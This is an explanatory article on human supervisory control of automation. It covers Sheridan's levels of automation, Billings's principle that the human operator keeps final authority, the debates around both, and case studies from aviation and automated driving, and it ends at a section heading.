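# Human supervisory control and human-centered automation: who holds final authority over a machine that acts

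## What supervisory control is and how authority is graded

In human supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, while a computer uses its own sensors and actuators to control the machine continuously. For example, an airline pilot starting a descent on autopilot turns a selector knob until the window beside it shows the desired descent angle, such as 3.3 degrees. The autopilot then moves the control surfaces while the pilot watches the instruments, ready to enter a new angle or switch the autopilot off.

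Power stations, chemical plants and automated factories run in much the same way. Developers now apply this arrangement, and level schemes modelled on the one below, to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In every case somebody has to decide who holds final authority, meaning the power to determine what the system does when human and machine disagree, or when one of them does nothing. Charles Billings, who set out human-centered automation as a design approach for aircraft, held that final authority must stay with the responsible human. Whether it can depends a good deal on how a person's instruction becomes a machine's action, and on how much of the decision-making the designers have given to the machine.

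### Underwater beginnings

The standard account of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and developed from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control vehicles equipped with sensors and mechanical arms. Direct remote control worked badly under the sea because the water was often too murky for cameras and the link between operator and vehicle added delay and noise. Full automation wasn't feasible either, because many underwater jobs differ each time and nobody in the 1970s could build a robot that handled that variation. The compromise was to give the vehicle a modest computer and leave the planning to a person.

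Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, tested the compromise on SUPERMAN, a computer-controlled manipulator. The human operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine handled the well-defined ones. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator steers the arm onto the nut, which could be anywhere and at any angle, and presses a button to record the position. The program then makes the arm grip the nut, turn it half a turn and pull. If the pull meets more than a preset force, the nut is still on its thread, so the arm goes back and turns it again. The operator chooses the nut and the force limit, but the program stops the turning when a force sensor reads below that limit, which means the nut is free.

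*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gives two definitions of supervisory control. Under the strict definition, a computer must close a control loop by sensing the results of its own actions and adjusting them, with no more than a blanket authorisation from the person. The looser definition also includes a computer that translates a person's orders into detailed actions, or condenses data for display, without any feedback of its own. The two kinds of computer can look the same to the supervisor, who sees everything through the computer. The supervisor may therefore not know which kind is in use, or how much the machine decides by itself.

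The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with an office. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed work and report back a summary. The more capable the staff, the less the supervisor has to get involved. The analogy somewhat overstates the computer's abilities, since a human assistant who receives a strange order can ask whether the supervisor meant it.

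### One directive, down and back up

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, describes the four units of Sheridan's model in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005). The human supervisor is at the top. Below the supervisor, a human-interactive computer interprets the supervisor's directives and displays the state of the system. It passes commands to one or more task-interactive computers, each of which runs a feedback loop over part of the job. The controlled process, in this case the aircraft, is at the bottom.

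When the pilot enters 3.3 degrees, the human-interactive computer interprets the entry as a target and sends the necessary commands to the task-interactive computers. They measure the actual flight path, compare it with the target and move the actuators to close the gap, and the aircraft pitches down. Sensors then register the new path, the task-interactive computers return their status, and the human-interactive computer combines this information on the pilot's displays. Each task-interactive computer works only within the directive it has received, without information about the whole flight.

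This chain can fail even when every component works. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into mountainous terrain near Strasbourg. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, the pilot wanted an automatic descent at 3.3 degrees and entered the figure with a selector knob, but had not pressed the button that switches the system to flight-path angles. The computer was in vertical-speed mode and treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of around 150 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses a little under 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft was sinking nearly four times as fast as the crew intended. The status report did come back through the flight displays, which Inagaki notes held clues to the difference, but the crew did not notice until the last second. The pilots still had all their authority, but the machine was carrying out a directive they did not realize they had given.

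Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five jobs. The supervisor plans what the system should do over some period with the resources available, teaches the computer what it needs for that period, monitors the automatic action, intervenes in an emergency or when the task is complete, and learns from the experience. Sheridan and Hennessy add that these jobs happen on different timescales. The supervisor makes small adjustments constantly while monitoring, takes longer to give new instructions after an intervention, and applies lessons to planning over still longer intervals. In the simplest case, the supervisor does little more than monitor and intervene, as when a lift operator sees a passenger hurrying towards the closing doors and presses the "door open" button.

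Sheridan's *Automation*, a short note on the state of the field, lists six jobs for the supervisor, with diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. This extra job matters for authority because a supervisor can see that something is wrong and be able to switch the machine off without knowing whether that would help.

Inagaki's first reason for keeping a human supervisor instead of automating the remaining tasks is that designers cannot foresee every event in the lifetime of a system. Early designers tried to replace operators to improve efficiency or reliability, without much success. Operators stayed on site and, in effect, finished the design by adapting the system to situations its designers had not imagined. Sheridan and Hennessy gave a related reason in 1984. They believed that people would do far better than any optimising program in non-routine situations, because engineers could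 not write down the equations of the process or even the criteria for a good outcome. Their reason depends on what engineers can specify, so it can become outdated, while Inagaki's point about unforeseen events probably can't.

Even then, practice differed from "keep a human for the emergencies." In nuclear plants, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, electronics triggered the first response to an extreme abnormality, such as inserting boron rods or injecting coolant at high pressure. Operators took the follow-up actions and managed milder faults from start to finish.

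### Authority, responsibility, ability and control

Being "in charge" of an aircraft on autopilot can mean having control, final authority, ability or responsibility. Moment-to-moment control belongs to whatever is moving the control surfaces, which is the autopilot. Final authority belongs to the pilot, provided that the pilot can disconnect the autopilot and it stays disconnected. Ability means that an agent, human or machine, can do the job properly at this moment, with the information, skill and time available. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome afterwards.

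Designers can distribute authority, responsibility, control and ability independently, and often do so without noticing. The Strasbourg crew had final authority and, as pilots in command of an airliner, a lot of responsibility, but the machine had control. The crew lacked the ability to correct the descent because they did not know about it. People can also give up responsibility that no one has taken from them. Sheridan lists its "diffusion and abandonment" among the ways automation alienates the people who work with it.

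Researchers sometimes use "responsible" to mean performing a function, not being accountable for the result. Inagaki, following Sheridan, uses it this way in describing an arrangement in which the human or the computer "is responsible for a function".

In trading, the human and the machine take turns performing a whole function. Commercial flying depends on this. Pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during takeoff. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and let the automation handle vertical navigation, in cruise they often hand over both, and during descent they may take one back. Inagaki considers the alternative of permanently assigning each function to either the pilot or the automation. Four designs would be possible, from no automation to automation of both functions throughout every flight, and none of them is practical.

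When control is shared, a human and a machine work on the same function at the same time. The computer may extend what the person can do, as power steering does. On some aircraft, the pilot can instead extend what the autopilot does by adding force to a manoeuvre that seems too weak. The computer may also relieve the person of effort, as when a lane-keeping system adds torque to the driver's steering. Or the two may divide the function, with the driver steering while the computer holds the speed.

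A pilot who hands the cruise to an autopilot gives it temporary authority over that function. The pilot can take the function back at any time, and so keeps final authority. That authority would pass to the machine if it could stop the pilot from taking the function back, or could take it without being asked. When a human and a machine trade control, finding out who has final authority therefore requires knowing who can start a transfer of control and who can block one, because who has control at a given moment reveals little about it.

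### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's report on undersea vehicles also introduced the ten-step scale that most later writers use to describe how much a machine decides. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was meant to counter the idea, common at the time, that a system was either automated or not. The right-hand column below follows from the original scale but is not part of it.

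| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No action |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out if the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time | The action goes ahead |
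| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human if its own program so determines | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The action goes ahead |

Level 4 is advisory, meaning the machine recommends an action and the human carries it out. The step that matters most for authority is from level 5 to level 6. At both levels, the computer selects one action and can execute it, and the human has a chance to respond first. If the human does not respond, perhaps because they are asleep, busy with another alarm, or have not seen the message, the computer does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

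According to Inagaki, the human remains the final authority up to level 5, and designs from level 6 upward violate the principle of human-centered automation. That seems right when the human is silent but a little too strict when the human disagrees, because a timely objection at level 6 still prevents the action. From level 7, an objection comes too late. The human therefore loses final authority in two steps, and a designer who says that "the human can always override" may have level 6 in mind, where this is true only if the human is present and attentive.

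Levels 7, 8 and 9 all give the human no say in the action and differ only in what the human learns afterwards. The scale in effect mixes how much permission the computer needs with how much it reports. It also does not account for whether the human can undo what the computer has done, which in many settings would matter more than a prompt report.

*Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving* (Inagaki, 2016) illustrates the levels with messages from a self-driving car that is ten seconds from leaving the conditions its automation was designed for. At level 4, the message contains only that fact, and the driver must draw the conclusion. The level-5 message adds a question about whether the driver could take over. At level 6, the driver learns that the automation will switch off in ten seconds. The level-7 message comes after the automation has switched off, and at level 9 there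 is no message.

If the driver has dozed off and doesn't answer, a level-5 design doesn't hand over control, and the car continues under automation into conditions its makers excluded. A level-6 design switches the automation off on schedule, leaving nobody driving. The level-5 design preserves the driver's authority, but it isn't obviously safer. Inagaki's slides then describe a design with a better default, in which the car prompts the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't, brings itself to a minimal-risk condition.

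The same slides include level 6.5, which Sheridan and Verplank did not have. Inagaki, with Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray, added it between levels 6 and 7 in the late 1990s. At this level, the computer announces what it is going to do and does it immediately. Level 6 gives the human time to veto an action, but an emergency may not allow that time. At level 7 the computer acts without waiting, and the human learns of the action only as it happens. This can produce what researchers call an automation surprise, in which an operator wonders what the machine is doing and why. According to Inagaki's 2005 paper, level 6.5 is meant to avoid such surprises where automatic action is indispensable for safety. His Japanese primer, *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation", 2018), calls the gap between levels 6 and 7 important for both theory and practice. In the car, a message tells the driver that control has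 switched to emergency mode as the switch happens. The message can help the driver understand the manoeuvre, but level 6.5 belongs with level 7 in terms of authority because the driver has no veto.

One machine can also operate at several levels. The Aegis naval combat system has a manual mode, a mode that automates the whole weapon-delivery process except for pressing the fire button, which an operator must do, and a fully automated mode for threats that leave the crew too little time to respond. If the operator does nothing, the system fires in the third mode but not in the second.

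### Grading one system stage by stage

A single number gives little indication of which parts of the work are automated. The original scale covered choosing an action and carrying it out, so it could not describe a machine that gathers all the information but decides nothing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, assigned a separate level of automation to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action.

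Inagaki illustrates all four stages with the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which airliners carry to prevent mid-air collisions. To acquire information, TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio at 1030 megahertz, receives replies at 1090 megahertz, and decodes them to obtain position and altitude. It then analyses this information by testing range and altitude to determine whether another aircraft is a threat. He describes both stages as highly automated, and the pilots have no part in either.

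At the decision stage, TCAS selects a climb or descent that will give enough vertical separation, and coordinates the choice with the other aircraft if it also has TCAS. The crew then receives a "resolution advisory", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and should respond within five seconds. Pilots may disregard the advisory when they are sure it is wrong, so Inagaki's 2003 chapter puts the decision stage at level 4. He also puts the action stage at level 4, because TCAS has no mechanical means of moving the aircraft.

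Both of those grades are debatable. The device contributes nothing to moving the controls, so it could just as well be at level 1 for action, and two careful people applying the scale might well disagree about it. The pilots also have less freedom to decide than "level 4" suggests. Inagaki stresses how risky it is to ignore an advisory or do the opposite, because the other aircraft is manoeuvring on the matching half of the same plan. The scale shows that the pilots may refuse, but it doesn't measure how dangerous refusing would be or whether five seconds is long enough to reach a confident judgment.

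The stages have been more useful for specifying where automation should stop. Inagaki quotes Sheridan on the conclusions of a National Research Council committee on air traffic control. The members argued at length before favouring extensive automation of the first two stages, gathering information and analysing it, where machines already did most of the work. They wanted human controllers to go on making the decisions, with an exception for some decision aids that engineers were still developing. Pilots were responsible for implementation and had passed most of it to autopilots. According to an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, controllers' tools are moving in roughly that direction, with decision support at levels 2 to 5, where the system does not act without human approval.

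### Objections to the levels, and a defence

Many researchers would rather not use the scale. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and robots, object that levels describe who does a task but leave out how the parties depend on each other while doing it. A robot that performs a task alone still needs someone who can see what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next and redirect it, and raising its level of automation may make all of that harder. The Strasbourg crash supports their objection, because the division of work between crew and autopilot was ordinary, but the crew did not realize what the autopilot was doing.

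Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects that the scale has only one dimension, so each gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, while the person frames the picture and decides when to take it. This approach is useful for designers who assume they have to choose between automation and control. It helps less with final authority, which the camera example doesn't test because nothing bad happens if the person never presses the button. When human and machine commands for the same action conflict at the same moment, one has to override the other, however high the design scores on both dimensions.

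The most damaging criticism of levels of automation is empirical. Human factors researchers have long hoped to use levels to predict how people will perform, usually expecting high levels to reduce workload but erode manual skill and situation awareness. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that pooled 18 experiments. Only four of these used participants other than students, and one of the four used military personnel working outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. Across these five studies, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance in one, worse in another, and no reliable difference in three. Situation awareness did not fall in any of the four studies that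 measured it, and it rose among the nuclear operators.

Five experiments are not many, and a small experiment that finds "no reliable difference" may have missed a real one. The two critics also doubt the ranking method behind these figures, which they borrowed from the meta-analysis, and they accept that levels may predict performance well enough in simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours. But the evidence does undercut the confident use of such predictions for cockpits and control rooms. The results of an older laboratory experiment by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also fitted a simple ladder poorly. Performance was worse when human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but hardly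 improved performance.

Practitioners have also found levels of automation hard to use. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found in 2013 that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of the levels and later dropped them. Pilots select the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system independently, and the resulting combinations do not form a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a chief software architect at Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody did.

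Kaber has become the best-known defender of the levels. According to his critics, he concedes that the experimental results conflict and proposes finer-grained models as the remedy. In the meantime, he argues, levels are useful, are the best thing human factors research can offer designers, and should not be discarded without a replacement. He also points to the car industry, where the standards body SAE has adopted a set of driving-automation levels. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that this set leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, and that being the only theory available does not justify keeping one that fails to predict. They mock the idea that a 65-year-old approach is still in its infancy. This is slightly unfair, because they count from a list of human and machine strengths that Paul Fitts edited in 1951, long before the ten levels were proposed.

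Sheridan's own defence is more modest. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers the complaint that the levels give no guidance for design by noting that the original 1978 paper never intended any. This defence works less well for the 2000 paper, which Sheridan also co-wrote, because there Parasuraman and colleagues offered the four-stage model as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated", and to what extent. The evidence from expert work gives little support to that larger claim. But it does not undermine using the scale to describe what happens, for a given machine and a given action, if the human objects and if the human says nothing. Billings's principle needs only this descriptive use.

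## The principle that the human keeps final authority

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Billings, a former flight surgeon working at NASA's Ames Research Center, made the pilot's final authority a rule for designers. Automation seemed to be making flying safer at the time. Highly automated airliners with a crew of two had been in service for ten years, and US accident rates had stayed level or fallen. The Boeing 757 and 767 had suffered one fatal accident between them. Crashes in which a crew flew a sound aircraft into the ground had dropped sharply since 1975, when airliners began to carry terrain warning devices.

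The falling rates hid a new kind of accident that arose from how crews and automation interacted. At Detroit and Dallas, crews apparently took off without checking the aircraft's configuration (the setting of the flaps and similar surfaces), and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. An Indian Airlines A320 hit the ground on approach to Bangalore while its automation was working as designed, but in a mode unsafe for the circumstances. Off San Francisco, the crew of a China Airlines 747 didn't notice that the autopilot was working at its limits after an engine failure. Incident reports also suggested that pilots had come to use some backup warnings as their main reminder after years of always receiving them.

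Forecasters expected passenger numbers to grow by 75 percent by the end of the century, so even a constant accident rate would have meant more crashes. By 1989 the Air Transport Association, which represented the US airlines, had concluded that it was no longer safe to assume that as much as possible should be automated. Its main worry was the "lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding which tasks should go to the machine and which to the pilot. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reports that in 1976 a researcher named Edwards had already put "unclear philosophies" of the partnership between people and machines first in a list of design problems. The same list included the habit of automating whatever could be automated, whether or not it was desirable.

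### From responsibility to command

Billings's philosophy starts from the premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. He therefore takes it as an axiom that the pilot must be in command. Several corollaries follow, mostly about what command requires.

To command a flight effectively, a pilot must take an active part in it, either by flying the aircraft or by directing the people and machines that do. This requires information, without which decisions "approach randomness". Because automation can fail, the pilot also needs information about the automation in order to monitor it. Monitoring means comparing what a machine does with what it should do, so the machine's normal behaviour must be predictable.

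The remaining corollaries apply in both directions. Pilots fail too, so the machines should monitor the pilots. Each side also needs information about the other's intent, because without it a monitor can't tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. Billings gives the example that a computer can't distinguish a pilot who has decided to do nothing from one who has forgotten to act. He also cites a study of incident reports in which handling an in-flight emergency led to a further problem in about a third of cases, and he thinks better communication of intent would have prevented some of these further problems.

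Billings's second argument for human command, like Inagaki's case for keeping a human supervisor, rests on unforeseen events, such as the catastrophic engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. It doesn't depend on responsibility. He wrote that computers could respond to new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains. Because digital systems also fail unpredictably, he concluded that designers must never let automation put an aircraft into a condition that a human could not manage if the automation failed.

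Better machines than those of 1991 would weaken that argument, but the argument from responsibility would still apply, however much the machines improved, as long as the law and the public held the pilot responsible.

Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and gives that pilot final authority over it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations to the extent the emergency requires, and must send a written report if the regulator asks for one. The international rules of the air, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes as Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, also give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. They make that pilot responsible whether or not he or she is handling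 the controls, and permit departures from the rules where safety makes them absolutely necessary.

Billings describes the US rule as conferring "essentially unlimited authority". This slightly overstates the pilot's power, which in an emergency extends only as far as the emergency requires. These provisions also govern the pilot's authority in relation to regulators, controllers, the airline and passengers, not what a manufacturer may program the flight computers to do. In 1991 the Airbus A320 was already flying with software that kept pilots within a preset range of manoeuvres, yet its pilots were still the final authority in law. Billings therefore needed a further argument to get from the pilot's legal authority to conclusions about how the aircraft should be designed.

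### Accountable and subordinate machines

Billings turned the principles into a list of attributes that designers should build in, and arranged them in pairs at the suggestion of Delmar Fadden of Boeing. In most pairs, more of one attribute tends to mean less of the other. For instance, a highly adaptable system is harder to predict, and a flexible one is harder to understand. The pair most relevant to authority is accountability and subordination.

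An accountable machine can explain its actions when the pilot asks. Older automation hardly needed this attribute because it acted only on a specific and immediate instruction. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, then entering service, had controllers that rearranged the fuel, electrical and other systems by themselves after certain failures. Its pilots could call up a diagram to see what had happened, if they had time, and could undo the change by taking over the system manually, although the design did not encourage this. When there is no time for an explanation, as in avoiding a collision, Billings wants the explanation to come earlier. The machine can give notice, as TCAS does with a traffic advisory before it recommends a manoeuvre, or pilots can learn its rules so thoroughly that they have already accepted what it will do.

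For Billings, subordination means that the machine should never take command except in situations defined beforehand, and that even then the pilot must be able to countermand it easily. Inagaki reads the principle more strictly, so that every design from level 6 upward breaks it, whereas Billings allows a machine to act first in a known emergency if the pilot can reverse the action. Billings expected proposals for terrain, traffic and windshear warning systems to fly the avoiding manoeuvre themselves, and asked whether the industry should allow this. He rejected a machine like Hal, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001*. He thought such a machine was almost within technical reach, but "not acceptable philosophically as long as human operators remain responsible for the outcome".

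Billings also worried about automation that had slipped out of pilots' command without anyone intending it. Some aircraft occasionally turned away from the runway when they should have lined up with it. One automatic mode allowed a descent at idle thrust regardless of the minimum safe altitude. Pilots of highly automated aircraft often asked what the machine was doing and why, and Billings thought they should never have needed to ask. To keep pilots involved, he considered whether they should have to consent to each control action (level 5) instead of stepping in only when they object (level 6).

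Distrust of automation can do as much damage as a fault in it. Some high-performance aircraft approached a selected altitude so fast that pilots doubted the automation would level off in time. When they tried to slow the climb, they disabled a function that had been working properly. A machine must therefore be predictable and also appear so to its supervisor, who may otherwise use final authority to override it when it is working correctly.

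Two of Billings's requirements, that automation resist human errors and that it tolerate those that get through, fit less comfortably with the rest. Crews had at least twice shut the fuel valves to both engines of a twin-engined airliner, which in flight is almost certainly a mistake. Billings wanted aircraft to prompt the pilot to confirm such an order before carrying it out, which leaves the pilot in command. But he also lists, among the possible means of resisting error, software that forbids certain actions under specified conditions. That takes final authority away from the pilot, at least for those actions, and is hard to reconcile with the principle that automation is subordinate to the human.

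### Moving the responsibility instead

Billings later applied the argument to air traffic controllers. Dekker, who was his research assistant at Ohio State University in the 1990s, recalls this in *Human-centred automation for ATM*. Under a plan called Free Flight, aircraft would no longer have followed regular routes. Its supporters accepted that controllers could not detect every conflict between aircraft and would have to rely on automation to do so. Billings objected that the controllers would still take the blame for a collision, and that it is wrong to hold people responsible for something they lack full authority over.

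This is a good objection to blaming the controllers, but a less convincing reason to give them command. If responsibility without authority is unfair, the unfairness can be ended either by restoring the authority or by relieving the person of the responsibility. Billings considers only the first because he treats responsibility as fixed. He quotes planners of an automated air traffic system who said that responsibility would remain with pilots and controllers, and observes that hardly anyone disputed it. Pilots and controllers did bear responsibility in 1991, and largely still do, but under rules that people wrote and could rewrite. Billings's own sentence about Hal applies only "as long as" the operators remain responsible.

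The fairness argument doesn't justify full authority either. A captain answers for a flight while depending on mechanics, weather forecasts and a controller's clearances. This is fair because the captain has enough knowledge and power to affect the outcome. A machine that overrode the captain in one narrow, well-understood situation would leave most of that knowledge and power intact, and the captain could reasonably be excused for what happened in that situation.

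Other people could take on the rest of the responsibility. The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020) cites the psychologist James Reason for the view that automation only moves human error from the operator to designers, maintenance staff and supervisors. If so, some responsibility could move to them too. In *Automation as alien* (2014), Sheridan thinks assigning responsibility is easy enough when hardware breaks, since the fault is usually detectable and the hardware's designer, installer or maintainer can take the blame. He finds most cases less clear. For example, the weather is unusual, the software was not written for quite this situation, and the crew slightly misunderstood what information the automation had or what it was doing. He argues that developers need a policy that allocates authority and responsibility together, in advance. Nothing in the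 argument prevents courts and legislators from dividing liability, though how they have done so is a separate matter.

Dekker's defence is that more than blame is at stake. Billings had found automated systems that limited controllers' authority in ways the controllers could not detect. He considered this unsafe and unethical, and a sign that developers and managers did not trust the professionals working for them. Moving the legal responsibility would not fix that. The secrecy is indefensible on almost any view, and Billings's definition of accountability already rules it out. The complaint about trust is weaker, because passengers also have a stake and would presumably accept some harm to controllers' standing in exchange for fewer collisions.

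### Drivers, and others short of training or time

Inagaki gives a more practical reason for joining authority to responsibility. Investigators of an air accident turn to the pilot first. If the pilot had to ask permission before acting to avert a crash, the delay could be fatal, so the pilot has enough authority to act at once without interference. This reasoning assumes that the pilot is the one who knows what to do and is ready to do it.

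The formal position on the road is much the same as in the air. The Vienna and Geneva conventions on road traffic require drivers to be in control of their vehicles at all times, and the Japanese government's programme for advanced safety vehicles treats the driver as responsible for driving safely, with technology in a supporting role. Inagaki thinks the principle still fails on the road, because a driver who is trying hard can miss a hazard or react too slowly. He imagines an assistance system that detects an imminent collision but does nothing because the driver, who holds final authority, has given no instruction. The system would comply fully with human-centered automation but would not help prevent the accident.

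Much of the difference comes from training. Pilots are trained regularly and must keep proving that they can handle complex automation. Drivers who have passed their test must maintain their skills on their own, and they can buy a car with advanced assistance without being taught to use it. Some older people would prefer not to drive but can't manage daily life without a car. Inagaki sees a basic problem in placing the same responsibility on all drivers. If many of them can't reasonably bear full responsibility, then that responsibility can't justify giving them final authority.

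The contrast with pilots has limits. Billings reported that US airlines were expanding so fast that new pilots had less experience and became captains sooner. After takeoff accidents at Denver and at New York's LaGuardia airport, investigators had criticised airlines for pairing two pilots who were both new to the aircraft. Billings also complained that designers had not always built automation for tired, distracted pilots of below-average ability working in bad conditions, which is when pilots need it most. A principle that relies on a well-trained human in command has to allow for flights that don't have one.

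Billings accepted that people can't do everything in the time available. He wrote that designers must automate a task if they can't simplify it and it is too urgent for a human. He also required that the pilot know the machine's rules beforehand and be able to override it afterwards. While the machine acts, the pilot has authority only in the sense of having already agreed to its rules. Inagaki went further and worked out mathematically when the machine should decide.

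### Sheridan's objections

The best-known critic of the principle is Sheridan, who had done more than anyone to define the human supervisor's role that it protects. In the subtitle of *Human centered automation*, Sheridan (1995) asked whether the phrase was an "oxymoron or common sense". He observed that the idea had become fashionable, although few people agreed on what it meant. Its supporters relied on the human as monitor, supervisor and backup, but it had become evident that people may perform badly in those roles.

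Billings reasoned that pilots must command and therefore must be able to monitor. Sheridan reasons in the opposite direction, from the finding that people are often poor monitors to the suggestion that their command may be only nominal. ICAO draws on both views, advising that a human-centred approach is key to designing automation while warning that people are "not particularly good" at monitoring it.

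Sheridan's book *Humans and Automation* (2002) lists ten meanings of "human-centered automation" and a difficulty with each. This summary relies on the Aerospace Corporation's slides, which adapt the list, so some of the wording may not be Sheridan's.

| What "human-centered" may mean | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Give people and machines the tasks each does best | Nobody agrees on how to do this |
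| Make the operator a supervisor of automatic systems | For many tasks, direct manual control may be best |
| Keep the operator in the decision and control loop | People can only control processes that vary more slowly than about once a second |
| Keep the human as final authority | This is not always safest, and in many systems the human does not deserve the trust |
| Make the operator's job easier or more enjoyable | This is fine only if the system performs as well as before |
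| Give the operator as much power as possible | The sense of power may be false |
| Support the operator's trust | Too much trust is a serious problem, and so is too little |
| Tell the operator everything he or she should want to know | Too much information overwhelms people |
| Minimise human error and variation | A good system tolerates some error |
| Find the best combination of human and machine for explicit objectives | Explicit objectives are often missing |

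Billings would have agreed with several of these difficulties. He warned that too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little, and he asked for systems that tolerate error. The only one he could not accommodate is the difficulty with final authority, because it denies the axiom. The last row of the table also conflicts with the axiom. If the explicit objective is safety, the best combination may give the machine final authority in some situations, and a design could then be human-centered in the tenth sense but not in the fourth.

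Even Billings used "human-centered automation" in more than one sense. He formally defined it as automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives, which does not mention command. A report by the National Academies adopted that definition. An organisation can therefore endorse human-centered automation without accepting the rule that the human keeps final authority, and this makes it hard to tell how much support the rule has.

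Sheridan did not propose that machines should generally prevail. Andrew (2003), reviewing *Humans and Automation*, reports that the book covers both when a person should override the machine and when the machine should override the person. People should take over when the automation malfunctions, or when it can't satisfy all its goals and somebody has to rank them by human criteria. The example of a machine overriding a person is an aircraft that automatically stops the pilot from putting it into dangerous positions. Sheridan's 2014 article adds that if a person must perform a function within a definite time and hasn't, automation "had better take control", at least to let the person recover. Sheridan was unsure that designers could define such situations well, or say how long the machine should wait before stepping in. He also doubted the opposite remedy, switching the automation off, because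 the person may then take much longer than its designers expect to work out what went wrong.

Defenders of the principle attribute poor monitoring to bad design. Billings argued that pilots have become poor monitors because machines do everything until they fail, and that a pilot who stays involved in normal flight will be ready for an abnormal one. He wanted designers to give pilots relevant tasks throughout the flight. This is a fair reply to Sheridan's paper, since performance in a badly designed role is weak evidence of performance in a better one. But it makes the principle depend on future designs, and it helps only where there is useful work for the pilot to do. Shneiderman (2020) similarly expects designs that combine high automation with high human control to be more reliable and safer. Neither reply addresses cases in which the person is involved and well informed but still makes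 the wrong decision.

In that case, the defence of human authority depends on who bears the burden of proof. Dekker, drawing on the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, holds that automation changes the nature of human error without removing it, and that on balance the human operator is an "irreplaceable check" on the system. Before anyone considers an alternative to human command, Billings would require designers to prove conclusively that their automation has no inadequacies and will not fail. Neither a machine nor a pilot could pass that test. Sheridan's objection requires only comparing how often the human and the machine would be wrong in a given situation. That comparison is the fairer standard when both error rates are known. Billings's caution has the most force in an emergency that nobody foresaw, because neither rate is known.

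## Whether a supervisor can use the authority in time

A pilot may have the legal right to overrule an autopilot, and a switch that works, and still be unable to prevent a crash, because overruling takes time. The pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it. The aircraft then needs time to respond. Authority to intervene is therefore useful only if

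*time to notice + understand + decide + act + time for the system to respond < time available*

The time available runs from when the problem becomes detectable to the last moment a correction would still work. The time a supervisor needs varies between people and occasions, so a designer can only estimate how often it will fit within the time available. A crew that is fast enough on an average day may be too slow when tired.

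### Warning times in the air and on the road

Inagaki compares how much notice different warnings give.

| Warning | Time before the predicted event |
|---|---|
| Collision advisory in an airliner | 15 to 35 seconds |
| Terrain caution in an airliner | About 40 to 60 seconds |
| Terrain warning in an airliner | About 20 to 30 seconds |
| Collision warning in a car | A few seconds |

Pilots have five seconds to respond to a collision advisory, which leaves at least ten seconds for the aircraft to climb or descend. Refusing takes longer than complying because the pilot must first find a reason to think the machine is wrong. Five seconds may be enough time to comply but not to find that reason, unless the pilot already knew something before the advisory that counts against it.

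The terrain system eases this problem by alerting the crew early. The caution typically comes 20 seconds or more before the warning, and the cockpit display uses colour to show the height of nearby terrain relative to the aircraft. The crew can use the interval to work out where they are, so they have less to understand when the warning sounds.

A driver usually gets no such interval, and has less training. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in which drivers took over from an automated car. Average takeover times were typically a few seconds, about as long as the notice a collision warning gives. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent or the request came with sound or vibration, and later when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. On real roads, drivers probably need longer than these averages to regain control, because putting hands on the wheel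 is only the first step and people in an experiment often suspect that a takeover is coming. The averages also don't describe the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

### Bainbridge's ironies

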